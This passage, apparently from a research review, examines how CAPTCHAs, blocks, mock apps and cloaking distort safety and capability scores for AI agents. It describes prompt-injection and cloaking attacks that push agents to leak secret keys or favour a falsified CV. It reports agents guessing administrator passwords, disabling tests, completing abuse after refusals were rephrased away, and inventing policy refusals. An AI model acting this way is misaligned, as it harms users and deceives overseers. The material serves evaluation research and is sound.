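Agreement was much lower on the runs that matter here. The human reviewers attributed 29 runs to environment errors, but the AI judges recognised only 19 of them. They labelled nine as agent failures and one as a pass. They also made the opposite mistake, excusing five runs that the reviewers considered agent failures. (Experts who later looked at the disagreements sided with the AI judges more often than with the first reviewers, so some of these may be human errors.)

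The AI judges' mistakes almost cancel out in this sample. The success rate is 73.8% with their labels and 73.9% with the reviewers'. Counting the reviewers' 29 environment errors as failures would lower it to 70.7%, so the overall score depends more on the decision to exclude these runs than on the judges' accuracy. But the judges' errors matter a great deal when measuring how often apps block an agent, because the judges missed about a third of the cases.

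The labels are difficult partly because a CAPTCHA doesn't always have to end a run. Alibaba's system lets an agent hand control to the user when a step needs a person, and then continue. An agent that gives up without asking for help may have made a mistake, but its screenshots could look much the same as those from a run where the user never responded, which may not be the agent's fault.

Alibaba's testing system also stops sending tasks to phones and accounts with known problems until someone has fixed them. This makes testing more efficient, but it probably also means agents are blocked less often than they would be on the phone of a customer whose account an app has already flagged as suspicious.

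### The case for emulators

Safety tests often need more control than real apps allow. Testers could hardly plant an attack in a real bank's app, or let an agent make hundreds of harmful transfers with customers' money. *Safactory* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a platform that runs agents in Android and other sandboxes. Testers can introduce attacks and disturbances during a task, then repeat the run many times in parallel to find failures that appear only after a long series of actions.

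Emulators also make it easier for others to repeat a test. Lee and colleagues chose apps whose installation files are open source or easy to find, so that other researchers can run the same versions. Commercial apps change more often. When Wu and colleagues installed the latest versions two months after building their benchmark, the agents' performance changed by up to 5%. That is small enough to compare two agents tested on the same day, but comparing results a year apart could be harder. Changes on a company's server can also alter an app's behaviour even when the installed version stays the same.

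For some questions, a simplified app on an emulator may be closer to real use than a commercial app on an emulator. A bank's app may let a long-standing customer's agent reach the transfer page but block an agent on an emulator. A mock-up with no checks at least lets the agent reach that page, as Guardio's fake shop let an agent reach the checkout.

### What a mock bank leaves out

MobileSafetyBench has 250 tasks in 13 apps. Some of the apps are in normal use, such as the note-taking app Joplin, but the banking, social media and share-trading apps are mock-ups. A few tasks can also lead to live websites, because the agent has a shortcut that opens Walmart's site in the emulator's browser.

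To avoid mistaking failure for caution, Lee and colleagues paired 100 high-risk tasks with 100 low-risk ones, all set in everyday situations. In one pair, the agent has to share a photo by Bluetooth, and the photo is either harmless or shows credit card details. The researchers measured how often agents completed each kind of task, and also how often they refused or asked for the user's consent. If an agent can't complete the harmless version, its failure at the dangerous one doesn't count as safe behavior.

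This design would also reveal an app that didn't work on the emulator, since the agent would fail at both versions. It would be less likely to reveal a check that only the high-risk version triggers. For example, a real bank might allow a small payment to a known contact but block a large one to a stranger, so the agent's low-risk results would look normal. Counting refusals separately helps here, because a blocked transfer would not count as a refusal.

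The mock-up has no bank behind it, so no company checks the device, scores the account or asks for further identification before a transfer. The harness also removes some interruptions, such as advertisements in the share-trading app, which a separate program closes. MobileSafetyBench can therefore show whether an agent is willing to make a dangerous payment, but not how often the payment would go through at a real bank or what the agent would try next if the payment failed.

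Benchmarks from 2026 that use physical phones fill only part of this gap. They run commercial apps, but mainly measure whether agents can complete everyday tasks. Wu and colleagues include several finance apps. One task uses the share-trading app Tonghuashun and asks the agent to filter shares by industry and profitability, then look at the most traded one. vivo's benchmark includes a measure of risk, and Alibaba's covers financial services. But Alibaba's researchers avoid tasks that depend on a particular bank card, because they can't reliably restore the card and account to the same state before each run.

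## How do blocks and CAPTCHAs distort capability and safety scores?

Testers have to decide how to score a run that ends in a CAPTCHA or an error page. Alibaba's researchers leave such runs out of their success rate, other evaluators count them as failures, and many don't say what they do. Counting a block as a failure in a capability test makes the agent look less able than it is, while a block in a safety test makes the agent look safer.

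### Capability scores

WebVoyager is a widely used benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, such as Amazon and GitHub. Akkil and colleagues compared 11 published results on it. Three counted CAPTCHAs as failures, and the other eight did not report how they handled them. The three had success rates between 53% and 81%, while the highest rate among the eight was 90.5%. How evaluators treated blocked runs may explain some of that difference, but nobody can tell how much. Eight of the 11 did not disclose the country they tested from, which can change what a site shows.

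Sometimes a block doesn't affect a WebVoyager score. Many of the original tasks don't require a particular site, so an agent that can't open a recipe website may find a suitable lasagne recipe through a search engine and pass. Akkil and colleagues' revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, names the site in each task and fails an agent that completes the task elsewhere.

They used this version to test OpenAI's Operator, by then an older agent. It completed 68.6% of the tasks, although OpenAI had reported 87% on the original benchmark. The 18-point gap can't be read as the effect of bot detection, because the tasks and grading also differed. Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones, while OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks from its own test. Two researchers assessed each of Operator's runs against written criteria, but OpenAI didn't disclose its grading method.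 The revised rules also let a person step in at a CAPTCHA and let testers repeat a run after an outside failure, which should have raised Operator's score.

Scoring the same results with and without unreachable sites helps show how much blocks can change a success rate. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that its developers tested on 100 tasks on live websites. Across all their runs, the agent answered about 55 correctly at least once. Another 16 tasks failed because the site was unreachable from the developers' network. The success rate is about 55% with those 16 tasks and about 65% without them. Bot detection may not explain all 16 failures, since regional restrictions and network faults can also make a site unreachable.

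In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) reported scores on two benchmarks with and without excluded tasks. Their agent completed 60.3% of all WebVoyager tasks, and 69.2% after they removed 107 that they considered impossible or outdated. Many of the removed tasks had problems other than blocking, so this increase is weak evidence of how much blocks affect scores. On Online-Mind2Web, they removed nine sites that restricted access from their network, and the score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%. Excluding blocked sites can therefore have a very small effect.

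Excluding tasks also changes what a benchmark measures, since the sites that remain are the ones with weaker defences. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) left out a Tripadvisor task because the site had started blocking visitors whose behaviour looked automated. One task makes little difference to a score, but if more sites start blocking agents, a benchmark could become easier while keeping its name. Akkil and colleagues recommend that maintainers formally remove any task that has become impossible and recalculate all earlier scores without it.

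Counting blocks doesn't correct the distortion in scores, because a struggling agent may trigger more of them. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on computers with restricted permissions and network access. Under the strictest policy it describes, 675 of 2,051 runs were blocked at least once. On tasks that the restrictions affected, failed runs contained 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones. The blocks may have caused some of these failures, but agents also kept repeating requests that the system had already denied. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 network denials. The paper describes these results as associations, not causes.

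### A safety score when most runs are blocked

In the gift card test, the tester wanted to know whether an agent would pay with someone else's card. Suppose the tester runs the test 200 times at a range of shops. In 150 runs, the shop blocks the agent before the checkout. In the other 50, the agent reaches the checkout, and in 10 of those it makes the fraudulent payment.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
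|---|---|---|
| Reported harm rate | 10 / 200 | 5% |
| Reach rate | 50 / 200 | 25% |
| Harm rate among runs that reached the checkout | 10 / 50 | 20% |
| Lowest possible rate without blocks | (10 + 0) / 200 | 5% |
| Highest possible rate without blocks | (10 + 150) / 200 | 80% |

The reach rate is the share of runs in which the agent got to the point where the harmful act was possible. Multiplying it by the harm rate among those runs gives the reported rate: 25% × 20% = 5%. If shops blocked a second agent less often, it might reach the checkout in 150 runs instead of 50. Even if it behaved exactly as the first agent did there, it would commit fraud in 30 runs, and its reported rate of 15% would make it look three times as dangerous.

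Nobody knows what the agent would have done in the 150 blocked runs. The rate without blocks could be anywhere from 5%, if it would have paid in none of them, to 80%, if it would have paid in all of them. More runs of the same kind would not narrow this range much, because the shops would presumably block most of those too.

The agent's real harm rate may not be 20%, because shops don't block at random. The figure would be a reasonable estimate if the blocks had nothing to do with the agent or the task, for example if an outage at the tester's cloud provider had interrupted 150 runs at random. But Gundelach and colleagues found that blocking depended heavily on which company delivered a site's pages, so the 50 runs probably come from a particular group of shops. If those shops sell different goods or have a different checkout, the agent may behave differently there.

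The agent's behaviour can also affect which runs get through. An agent that quickly tries several stolen card numbers is more likely to set off a fraud check than one that hesitates. The most harmful runs would then be among the 150, and 20% would be too low. But an agent that persists after a failed page may be more likely both to reach the checkout and to pay with the stolen card, in which case 20% would be too high. Blocks may also be concentrated in a few tasks. In *Permission Denied*, five of 88 tasks accounted for half of all blocked actions, so a tester who dropped every affected run would lose most of the evidence about some tasks but keep all of it for others.

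In a real test, some agents would refuse as soon as they read the instructions. They wouldn't reach the checkout either, but their refusal is evidence of safety, so a tester should not discard it with the blocked runs. If the agent had refused at the start in 30 of the 150 runs and shops had blocked the other 120, the highest possible rate would fall from 80% to 65%. The tester can make this correction only by recording refusals and blocks separately.

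The rate among runs that reached the checkout is still useful for estimating harm in deployment. An agent using a customer's browser, signed in to a long-standing account, might reach the checkout in 90% of attempts. If it paid fraudulently in 20% of those, the harm rate would be 18%, more than three times the reported rate. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way with the customer's account as it did in the test. The small number of runs adds uncertainty too. Even if the agent had committed no fraud in the 50 runs, its true fraud rate could be several per cent.

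### Inability can look like safety

An agent may also fail to do harm because it lacks the skill or the tools. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) gives figures for the test in which Google's agent was willing to make unauthorised account changes. In October 2025 the company tried five agents on 20 common kinds of abuse, including resetting another person's password and testing lists of card numbers. Its testers started with a plain request and, if an agent refused, rephrased it and then tried basic ways of disguising it.

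| Agent | Cases counted | Completed | Refused | Missing feature | Refusals overcome by retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Manus | 18 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The agents completed 81 of the 89 cases. hCaptcha recorded only two lasting refusals, both by Comet, but 16 cases in which an agent lacked a necessary feature. For example, Atlas could not open the browser's developer tools. A score based on completed abuse would make Atlas look safer because of that limitation, but only until OpenAI added the feature.

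However, the columns overlap, and hCaptcha doesn't explain why. Claude Computer Use completed all 18 of its cases but still has three under "missing feature", so readers can't tell how many of the eight uncompleted cases were due to missing features. The number of refusals is also small partly because the testers overcame 15 others by retrying. A test that recorded only an agent's first answer would have counted those as refusals.

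hCaptcha's commercial interest is plain in the report, which ends by promoting the company's own product for detecting browser agents. Wolffarth (2025), in *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't*, brought the same test to a trade publication's readers, and he manages hCaptcha's enterprise business. The agents are also more than a year old. The figures are better evidence that missing features can pass for caution than of how today's agents behave.

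Academic researchers had noticed a similar problem earlier. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email. Its 629 test cases combine ordinary tasks with attackers' goals in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging apps. In each case, a program checks the state of the apps to see whether the attacker achieved the goal. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded.

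More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found this unsurprising, because weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they try. An agent that tried to send money to the attacker but entered the wrong account number would count as having resisted the attack. The best of these 2024 models solved fewer than 66% of the ordinary tasks even without an attack. Current models are far more capable, so their mistakes probably hide less of their vulnerability.

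Bot detection could hide the vulnerability of even a highly capable agent. If a site blocks the agent before it opens the page with the attacker's text, the attack fails and the attack success rate falls, even though the agent never had to resist it. AgentDojo also measures how many ordinary tasks each model completes without an attack, which would reveal a general inability to use the apps. On a live website, this measure would help detect blocking only if the ordinary task took the agent to the same page as the attack.

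*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that safety assessments often rely on whether something blocked the visible harm, and that a blocked action does not show that the model is aligned. A company can reasonably count the block when assessing the safety of its whole product, provided that the same protection exists in deployment, but not when assessing the model itself.

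### When a tool returns nothing

Some blocks produce no error message. A site may return an empty list with a success code, and the agent then has to work out whether there are no results or something has gone wrong. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) studied how agents explain this to a user. The study gave four older models (two versions of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3) access to 12 simulated business tools. The user made an ordinary request, such as for an account balance or a patient's allergies, and the tool reported success but returned an empty, incomplete or unreadable answer.

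In 56.6% of 396 valid runs, the agent presented the missing data as a real result. In 43.2%, it acknowledged a technical failure. In one run (0.25%), it wrongly attributed the missing data to a restriction on what it could do.

Singh's definition of a false result is broad enough to include both an agent that invents a balance of zero and one that reports finding no transactions after receiving an empty list. The second answer could be a sensible reading of what the tool returned, so the 56.6% is not a rate of outright invention. She also excluded 84 of the original 480 runs because of errors. Almost all of these involved the Llama models, which often kept retrying when they received an unfamiliar error code.

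When Singh added a sentence telling the models to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted information, refusals that cited an invented policy rose from 1 of 396 runs to 15 of 380 (3.95%). In one case, an agent that was asked for a patient's allergies said that privacy and security protocols prevented it from accessing them. The tool had returned no usable data, and neither its description nor the instructions prohibited the request. The model may have applied the new instruction too broadly, but its explanation for the missing data was still wrong.

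Invented refusals could distort some safety scores substantially, even though the overall rate was only 3.95%. Nine of the 15 came from the medical records tool, which accounted for at most 32 runs, so the rate for that tool was at least 28%. None came from the financial or operational tools. Safety tests often use sensitive data and cautious instructions, so they may be especially likely to produce false refusals.

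This complicates the advice to count refusals separately from blocks. A grader who reads only the agent's final message would record a principled refusal, even though the agent requested the data and would presumably have handed it over. To catch this, the grader would have to compare the message with what the tool returned. On a live website that quietly withholds content, even the tool's log may look normal.

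### Tests without defenders

Removing every obstacle creates the opposite problem. A mock bank with no fraud checks lets every attempted transfer through, so a test using it will overstate how often customers would lose money at a bank that blocks some transfers.

A recent cyber test has a similar limitation. AISI had disabled the tested models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions available to the public. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6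 Sol failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other differences from a real attack. Automated protection ran on the network's computers, but there was no security team, and neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents. A configuration mistake also gave the models better initial access than AISI intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, during which a company with staff watching its network might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off.

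The network had no defenders to respond to any intruder, human or AI, so this is a case of missing defences rather than of software detecting a test. AISI had pointed out a related weakness in its earlier ranges, where models were not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. A model in such a test has little reason to avoid alerts, so its behaviour may not show what it would do if an alert could end the attack.

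The lack of defenders probably makes the success rate higher than it would be against a well-staffed company. But many companies have no defenders, and Zorz notes that the range also lacked the old systems and real users found in ordinary networks, which can give attackers other ways in. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rate, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, also faced no defenders.

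### Obstacles can provoke unsafe behaviour

Besides preventing or hiding harm, an obstacle can lead an agent to do something it would not have tried otherwise. In the incident HUMAN Security described, the agent turned to loyalty points after the company's software blocked its card payments. Testers would not have seen this behavior in a mock shop that accepted the first card.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence, although its agents were repairing software, not using websites. The researchers took 102 repair tasks that an agent could solve and introduced one of 12 problems into the agent's working environment. Six were barriers that the agent could not remove without outside help, such as a source folder it had no permission to change. The researchers ran eight models with a limit of 80 steps, totaling 19,371 runs across all conditions.

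For each barrier, the study defined the evidence an agent would need to know that it was stuck. With a locked folder, for example, the agent has enough evidence once the computer has rejected its edit and refused to change the folder's permissions. Agents obtained sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs with such barriers, after an average of seven or eight steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% continued until they reached the limit.

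Some of those later calls were unsafe. Agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected login details, or disabled the tests that their repair was supposed to pass. Chen and colleagues counted these requests even when the computer refused them, so that a failed attempt did not look like good behaviour. In 3.89% of runs, the agent made at least one unsafe request after the evidence. The rate varied greatly between models, with 18.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and about 4% for GPT-5.6 Sol across all runs with these barriers.

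Every unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help. This timing is weak evidence on its own, because agents usually had that information within the first tenth of the available steps, and most of their activity came later. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Agents received a tool for asking a person for help and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs with an unsafe request made after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help dropped from 3.89% to 0.68%. Part of the drop occurred because asking for help ended the run, which left less time for unsafe requests. Even so, the same barrier led to much less unsafe behaviour when agents had an acceptable way to stop.

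In deployment, a customer may be available to solve a CAPTCHA or answer a question, but there is often nobody to ask during an automated test. If the test harness also can't record a request for help, the agent may try a workaround it wouldn't have needed in deployment, and the test would then overstate the harm. A mock website without obstacles could understate it, because an agent that can edit a folder or complete a purchase in the usual way doesn't need a workaround.

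Less systematic evidence from other settings points the same way. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to use aggressive or unauthorised methods when something obstructed a computer task. One agent repeatedly forced an office program to close and ignored its document-recovery warnings. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists obstacles on the usual path, which it calls "environmental friction", among the pressures that can lead an agent to break rules. Neither paper measures how often a website's CAPTCHA or error page has the same effect.

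A test can put an agent under this kind of pressure while leaving the harmful act possible. In many of the office tasks in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), an agent can fully meet its goal only by breaking a rule, for example by touching a payment that lacks an approval. The people who could approve an exception are away, so the agent can either stop and report what remains or break the rule and finish. The tester can observe which it chooses because the rule forbids the act but doesn't block it.

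On a live website, the tester has to check what the agent did after it was blocked. In the gift card example, an agent that couldn't reach one shop's checkout might have tried the stolen card at another shop or guessed the password to a customer's account. A grader who checked only for the original purchase would miss both, and the reported 5% would be too low even as a measure of the harm that occurred. The 5% might also be too high as a lower limit on the rate without blocks. If some of the 10 fraudulent payments came after a CAPTCHA or a failed page, the agent might not have made them if nothing had blocked it.

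## What happens when a site shows agents a different page instead of blocking them?

A block usually leaves some evidence, such as an error page or an unfinished task. Suppose the shop in the gift card test lets the agent in but shows it a page that lists every gift card as out of stock, although customers can still buy them. The agent looks for another card, finds none and reports this. The run ends normally, the log contains only successful page loads, and the screenshots show an ordinary shop. A grader would record no fraud and have no reason to exclude the run.

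Only comparing the agent's page with a customer's copy would reveal the change. Website owners used this technique, called cloaking, long before AI agents existed, and researchers have studied how they use it on search engines.

### Pages hidden from search crawlers

Search engines use crawlers to decide which pages to list and which advertisements to accept. A site that sells counterfeit handbags can show the crawler a harmless page and show people the shop. For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Google, obtained ten cloaking programs from underground sellers for $167 to $13,188 each. The programs chose which page to send based on the visitor's network address and browser, and on how the visitor reached the site. One came with a list of more than 50 million addresses that should get the harmless page, including those of search engines, security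 companies, cloud providers and universities.

The researchers then built a detector that loaded each page with 11 set-ups, ranging from a simple crawler on Google's network to a browser on a home connection, and repeated each visit three times. Many pages change from one visit to the next, so the detector compared the differences between set-ups with the differences between repeated visits from the same set-up. A news page that changed on every visit was less suspicious than a page that stayed the same for each set-up but differed between set-ups.

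Researchers used about 95,000 pages from popular websites and known counterfeit shops to train a classifier to detect cloaking. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the popular sites and missed 18% of the counterfeit shops. They then applied it to search results for luxury brands and to advertisements for weight-loss products and mobile apps. They found that 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the advertisements were cloaked, meaning they showed Google's crawler a different page from the one people saw.

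The researchers chose search terms that attract fraud, so the rates for ordinary searches are probably much lower. The figure for advertisements is also fairly uncertain, because if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.9% of honest advertisements too, about 180 of the roughly 1,000 it found would be false alarms.

Only about one in seven of the cloaked search results, and one in eight of the cloaked advertisements, used an error page. Most of the others redirected people to another address or changed the page's content. For example, a popular subtitles site showed visitors with Android phones an extra advertisement that sometimes looked like a notification from the phone. Someone who checked the site on a computer would not have seen it.

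### Do research crawlers see the same web as people?

Researchers who use automated browsers to study ordinary websites also need to know whether those browsers get the same pages as human visitors. *The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing* (Zeber, Bird and colleagues, 2020) compared a crawler with about 52,000 Firefox users who had agreed to share their data. In July and August 2019, the users made 30 million site visits, and the crawler, running on a Google cloud server, loaded about 102,000 pages.

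The researchers counted third-party domains, the addresses of other sites that a page contacts, often for advertising or tracking. On popular sites, the crawler's visits contacted a median of 11.6, compared with 4.5 for people's visits. For known trackers, the medians were 6.1 for the crawler and 1.9 for people.

The gap is large, but Zeber and colleagues think bot detection may have played a fairly minor part. The crawler started with an empty browser, and trackers exchange many messages to match their records when a new visitor arrives. A regular user's browser has already gone through this exchange. Firefox was also introducing protection against tracking cookies at the time, which may have lowered the number for people.

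The same researchers ran 15 identical crawlers at once from a single server. They compared what two crawlers loaded using Jaccard similarity, the number of items both loaded divided by the number at least one loaded. If two visits each contact ten domains and have nine in common, the similarity is 9 / 11, or about 82%. The average similarity was about 90% for third-party domains and 81% for the full addresses of the files the crawlers loaded. Two visitors can therefore receive slightly different pages even when a site has no way to tell them apart.

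Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements*, came closer to isolating the effect of automation. They visited 25,000 popular sites from a cloud provider, a university and a home connection. On each network they used two browsers, one plainly automated and one set up to resemble an ordinary desktop browser. They started all six visits to a site at almost the same moment and repeated the experiment three times.

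Very few sites refused a visitor outright, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the differences between visits. Only 72 sites always failed to load from the cloud but never from the other two networks. However, about 19% of advertising and tracking domains received at least about 1.4 times as many requests from one browser as from the other.

The realistic browser sent more requests to 9.8% of these domains, and the obviously automated one sent more to 8.9%. Jueckstock and colleagues believe that bot detection caused much of the difference, but they found it hard to explain why so many domains received more traffic from the obviously automated browser. Their realistic browser was still a program, so they expect the difference between a typical crawler and a real person to be at least as large.

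Krumnow, Jonker and Karsch (2022), in *Analysing and strengthening OpenWPM's reliability*, found that OpenWPM, a crawler used in at least 76 studies, was recognisable in every mode they tested. They searched 100,000 popular sites for scripts that could detect it and found them on about 14% of front pages. The share of sites rose to 19% when they also opened up to three more pages on each. Scripts on 356 sites looked specifically for OpenWPM.

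Advertising companies supplied many of these scripts, probably to avoid paying for ads that only a bot sees. An agent could therefore see the same products and prices as a customer but different ads. This would matter little in the gift card test but a lot in a test of whether agents click on deceptive ads.

The evidence on how much sites change their pages for automated visitors is inconsistent. Krumnow and colleagues point out that Zeber's crawler contacted more trackers than people did, while Cassel and colleagues found 84% less third-party traffic in an automated Firefox browser than in one without the usual automation tool. Part of the contradiction may arise because Zeber's team compared a crawler with people whose browsers had a history, while Cassel's team compared two browsers that researchers controlled.

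*Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) extends this research to AI agents and measures another cause of differences, the choices agents make when they click on cookie notices. These choices affect which scripts a page loads, so an agent that accepts all cookies may get a different page from a person who rejects them, even if the site treats both as ordinary visitors.

### Pages made for agents

The scam sites in *Cloak of Visibility* showed machines a harmless page and people a harmful one. An attacker who targets agents can do the reverse. Zychlinski (2025) demonstrated this in *A Whole New World* with an internal website he built at the software company JFrog. Human visitors saw ordinary technical documentation. When the server recognised an agent, it sent a page with instructions for the agent to prove its identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer.

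He tested the site with Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn. He reports that the attack succeeded in all cases but doesn't say how many times he tried it. The models are more than a year old. He didn't test a version of the site that showed everyone the harmful page, so the experiment doesn't show that cloaking made the agents more likely to obey. Cloaking helps an attacker because a user who opens the site to check will find nothing wrong.

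SPLX, which sells AI security, describes two of its own demonstrations in *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). Its websites recognised AI visitors by the name they gave. In the first, people saw an ordinary portfolio by an invented designer, while AI tools received a page that accused her of sabotaging products. Atlas and other tools repeated the accusations. ChatGPT and Perplexity each received only one version, so nothing on the page revealed the inconsistency that SPLX complains they missed.

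The second demonstration used CVs from five invented job candidates. Four were the same for every visitor, but the fifth showed AI visitors inflated job titles and extra achievements. Atlas gave that candidate 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave Atlas downloaded copies of the CVs that people saw, she scored 26 and came last.

The other four candidates had the same scores both times, which suggests that the altered CV, not the switch from web pages to files, caused the change. However, SPLX published only one ranking for each version. The altered CV contained false claims but no hidden commands, so it could have misled a human recruiter too. But because of the cloaking, a recruiter who opened the page to check Atlas's choice would have seen the honest CV.

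*AI Agent Traps*, which Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in March 2026, sorts attacks on agents into six classes. One class, attacks on what an agent perceives, includes "dynamic cloaking", in which a site detects an agent and adds harmful content that people don't receive. The paper cites only Zychlinski's work as evidence that malicious sites can do this, and reports no new observations of the attack.

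The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Such attacks show that a method can work, but not that criminals use it. Franklin and colleagues say that if agents had to disclose their identity, attackers could use the disclosure to single them out. Signed requests, which help an honest shop admit an agent, could also help attackers in this way.

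Researchers have found real websites with instructions aimed at AI agents, but these sites don't necessarily show agents a different page. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known kinds of prompt injection. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that most came from individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

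Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found two criminal campaigns that put instructions for agents in parts of a web page that people don't see. One campaign's site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other's imitated a cryptocurrency service. Agents and people received the same page, so an investigator could find the hidden text by reading the page's code.

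Google's search could easily have missed cloaked pages, because the archive contains only what its own crawler received. Zychlinski suggests a large-scale search for agent-only pages as future work. The demonstrations so far show that the attack is possible, but not how common it is.

### What cloaking does to a safety test

Scammers used the cloaking described in *Cloak of Visibility* to avoid crawlers, but it may also affect tests of AI agents. An agent in a customer's browser at home may look like a person and receive the scam. A tester's agent on a university or cloud network may receive the harmless page, because the cloaking program's list includes that network. The tester could then conclude that the agent avoids scams when it never saw one.

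The table shows which page each visitor would probably get from two kinds of malicious site.

| Visitor | Site that hides a scam from investigators | Site that targets an AI product by name |
|---|---|---|
| Customer using an ordinary browser | Scam | Harmless page |
| AI product in a customer's browser | Scam, if it looks like a person | Attack, if it gives its name |
| Research harness on a cloud server | Harmless page | Harmless page, unless it gives the product's name |
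| Auditor using an ordinary browser | Depends on the network | Harmless page |

The research harness may get the harmless page from both kinds of site, so a live test could make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose a tester makes 200 visits to sites that attack a particular AI product. The sites recognise the harness as that product in only 20 visits, and the agent obeys the attacker in 10 of those. The measured attack success rate is 10 / 200, or 5%. If the sites always recognised the real product, and it obeyed the attacker just as often when attacked, the rate would be 10 / 20, or 50%.

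The arithmetic is the same as in the gift card test, but the error is harder to correct because the 180 visits without an attack look like visits in which the agent resisted one. In the gift card test, the tester could find most of the blocked runs in the log and calculate a reach rate. Here, the tester would have to examine the pages the agent received, and might not know what to look for.

Repeating a test may not show how often an agent falls for a scam. Two of the cloaking programs that Invernizzi's team examined showed the real page to each network address only once in a given period, such as a day. If a tester ran an agent 50 times in a day from one address, at most one run would reach the scam. An agent that fell for the scam every time the page appeared would have a measured rate of at most 2%.

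Cloaking can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose an agent's log shows that it sent a secret key to a documentation site like Zychlinski's. An auditor opens the site in an ordinary browser, finds only documentation, and concludes that the agent leaked the key without any prompting. The developer might then spend weeks looking for the wrong fault. A saved copy of what the agent received would show whether the site had told it to send the key. A screenshot of the agent's version of the page would be enough in this case, but not if the attacker had hidden the instructions from view.

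Some tools already compare the pages that different visitors receive. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops serve agents, mentions an open-source program that does this. The program requests a shop's pages under the names of several AI bots and compares each result with the page a browser gets. This comparison could expose a simple rule like SPLX's, but it would probably miss a site that recognises agents by how they type or scroll.

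Testers can avoid some of this uncertainty by saving a page and giving every agent the same copy. That makes comparisons between agents fairer, but the result depends on which version the tester saved. The copy may lack the attack if it was saved with an ordinary browser, or the scam if it was saved with a crawler. And because a saved page is the same for every visitor, the test can't show how often a live site would send the harmful version.

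Saved copies also become outdated. Zeber and colleagues found that only about 25% of the addresses of fingerprinting scripts were the same after three weeks. Products and prices may change more slowly, but a copy from last month could still be a poor record of what an agent would see today.

### Harmless reasons for different pages

Two copies of a page usually differ for reasons unrelated to an attack. A shop may change its prices, language or stock according to the visitor's location. It may use a simpler layout on phones and recommend products based on earlier purchases. Companies also run experiments that show some customers a new design and others the old one. For these reasons alone, an agent on a foreign server with no purchase history could see a very different page than a regular customer would.

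Some sites make a simpler version for machines. Wang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's announcement of Markdown for Agents, named after a plain-text format that AI models can read more easily than a full web page. This helps agents, but an agent no longer reads the same page its user sees.

Invernizzi's team had to separate deceptive differences from harmless ones, which sometimes caused false alarms. Some sites had updated their content between visits, and other pages hadn't finished loading when the detector took its screenshot. In some cases, Cloudflare had shown a page saying it was checking the browser, which the detector mistook for cloaking.

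Invernizzi and colleagues also proposed that a search engine attach a short summary of what its crawler saw to each link. A user's browser could then warn the user if the page it received differed greatly from the summary. They acknowledged that this would cause false warnings on news sites and other pages that change often, because the summary would soon be out of date.

A site that shows agents a different page can affect a safety test even if it isn't attacking them. If a shop's simplified page leaves out a warning that a seller is unverified, an agent may buy from that seller without knowing the risk, which is different from ignoring a warning. The result would apply to customers whose agents receive the same simplified page, but perhaps not to those whose agents use the full website.

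## What does malware analysis teach about programs that behave differently under test?

Security analysts dealt with misleading tests long before anyone tested AI agents. To find out what an unfamiliar program does, they often run it in a sandbox, an isolated system that records which files the program changes and which servers it contacts. Some malware, or harmful software, checks for signs of a sandbox and avoids harmful actions when it finds them.

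Suppose a company's email filter runs every attached program in a sandbox before delivering it. One program finds signs that it is being analyzed and closes without doing anything, so the filter classifies it as harmless and delivers it to an employee. The program finds no such signs on the employee's laptop and encrypts the company's files.

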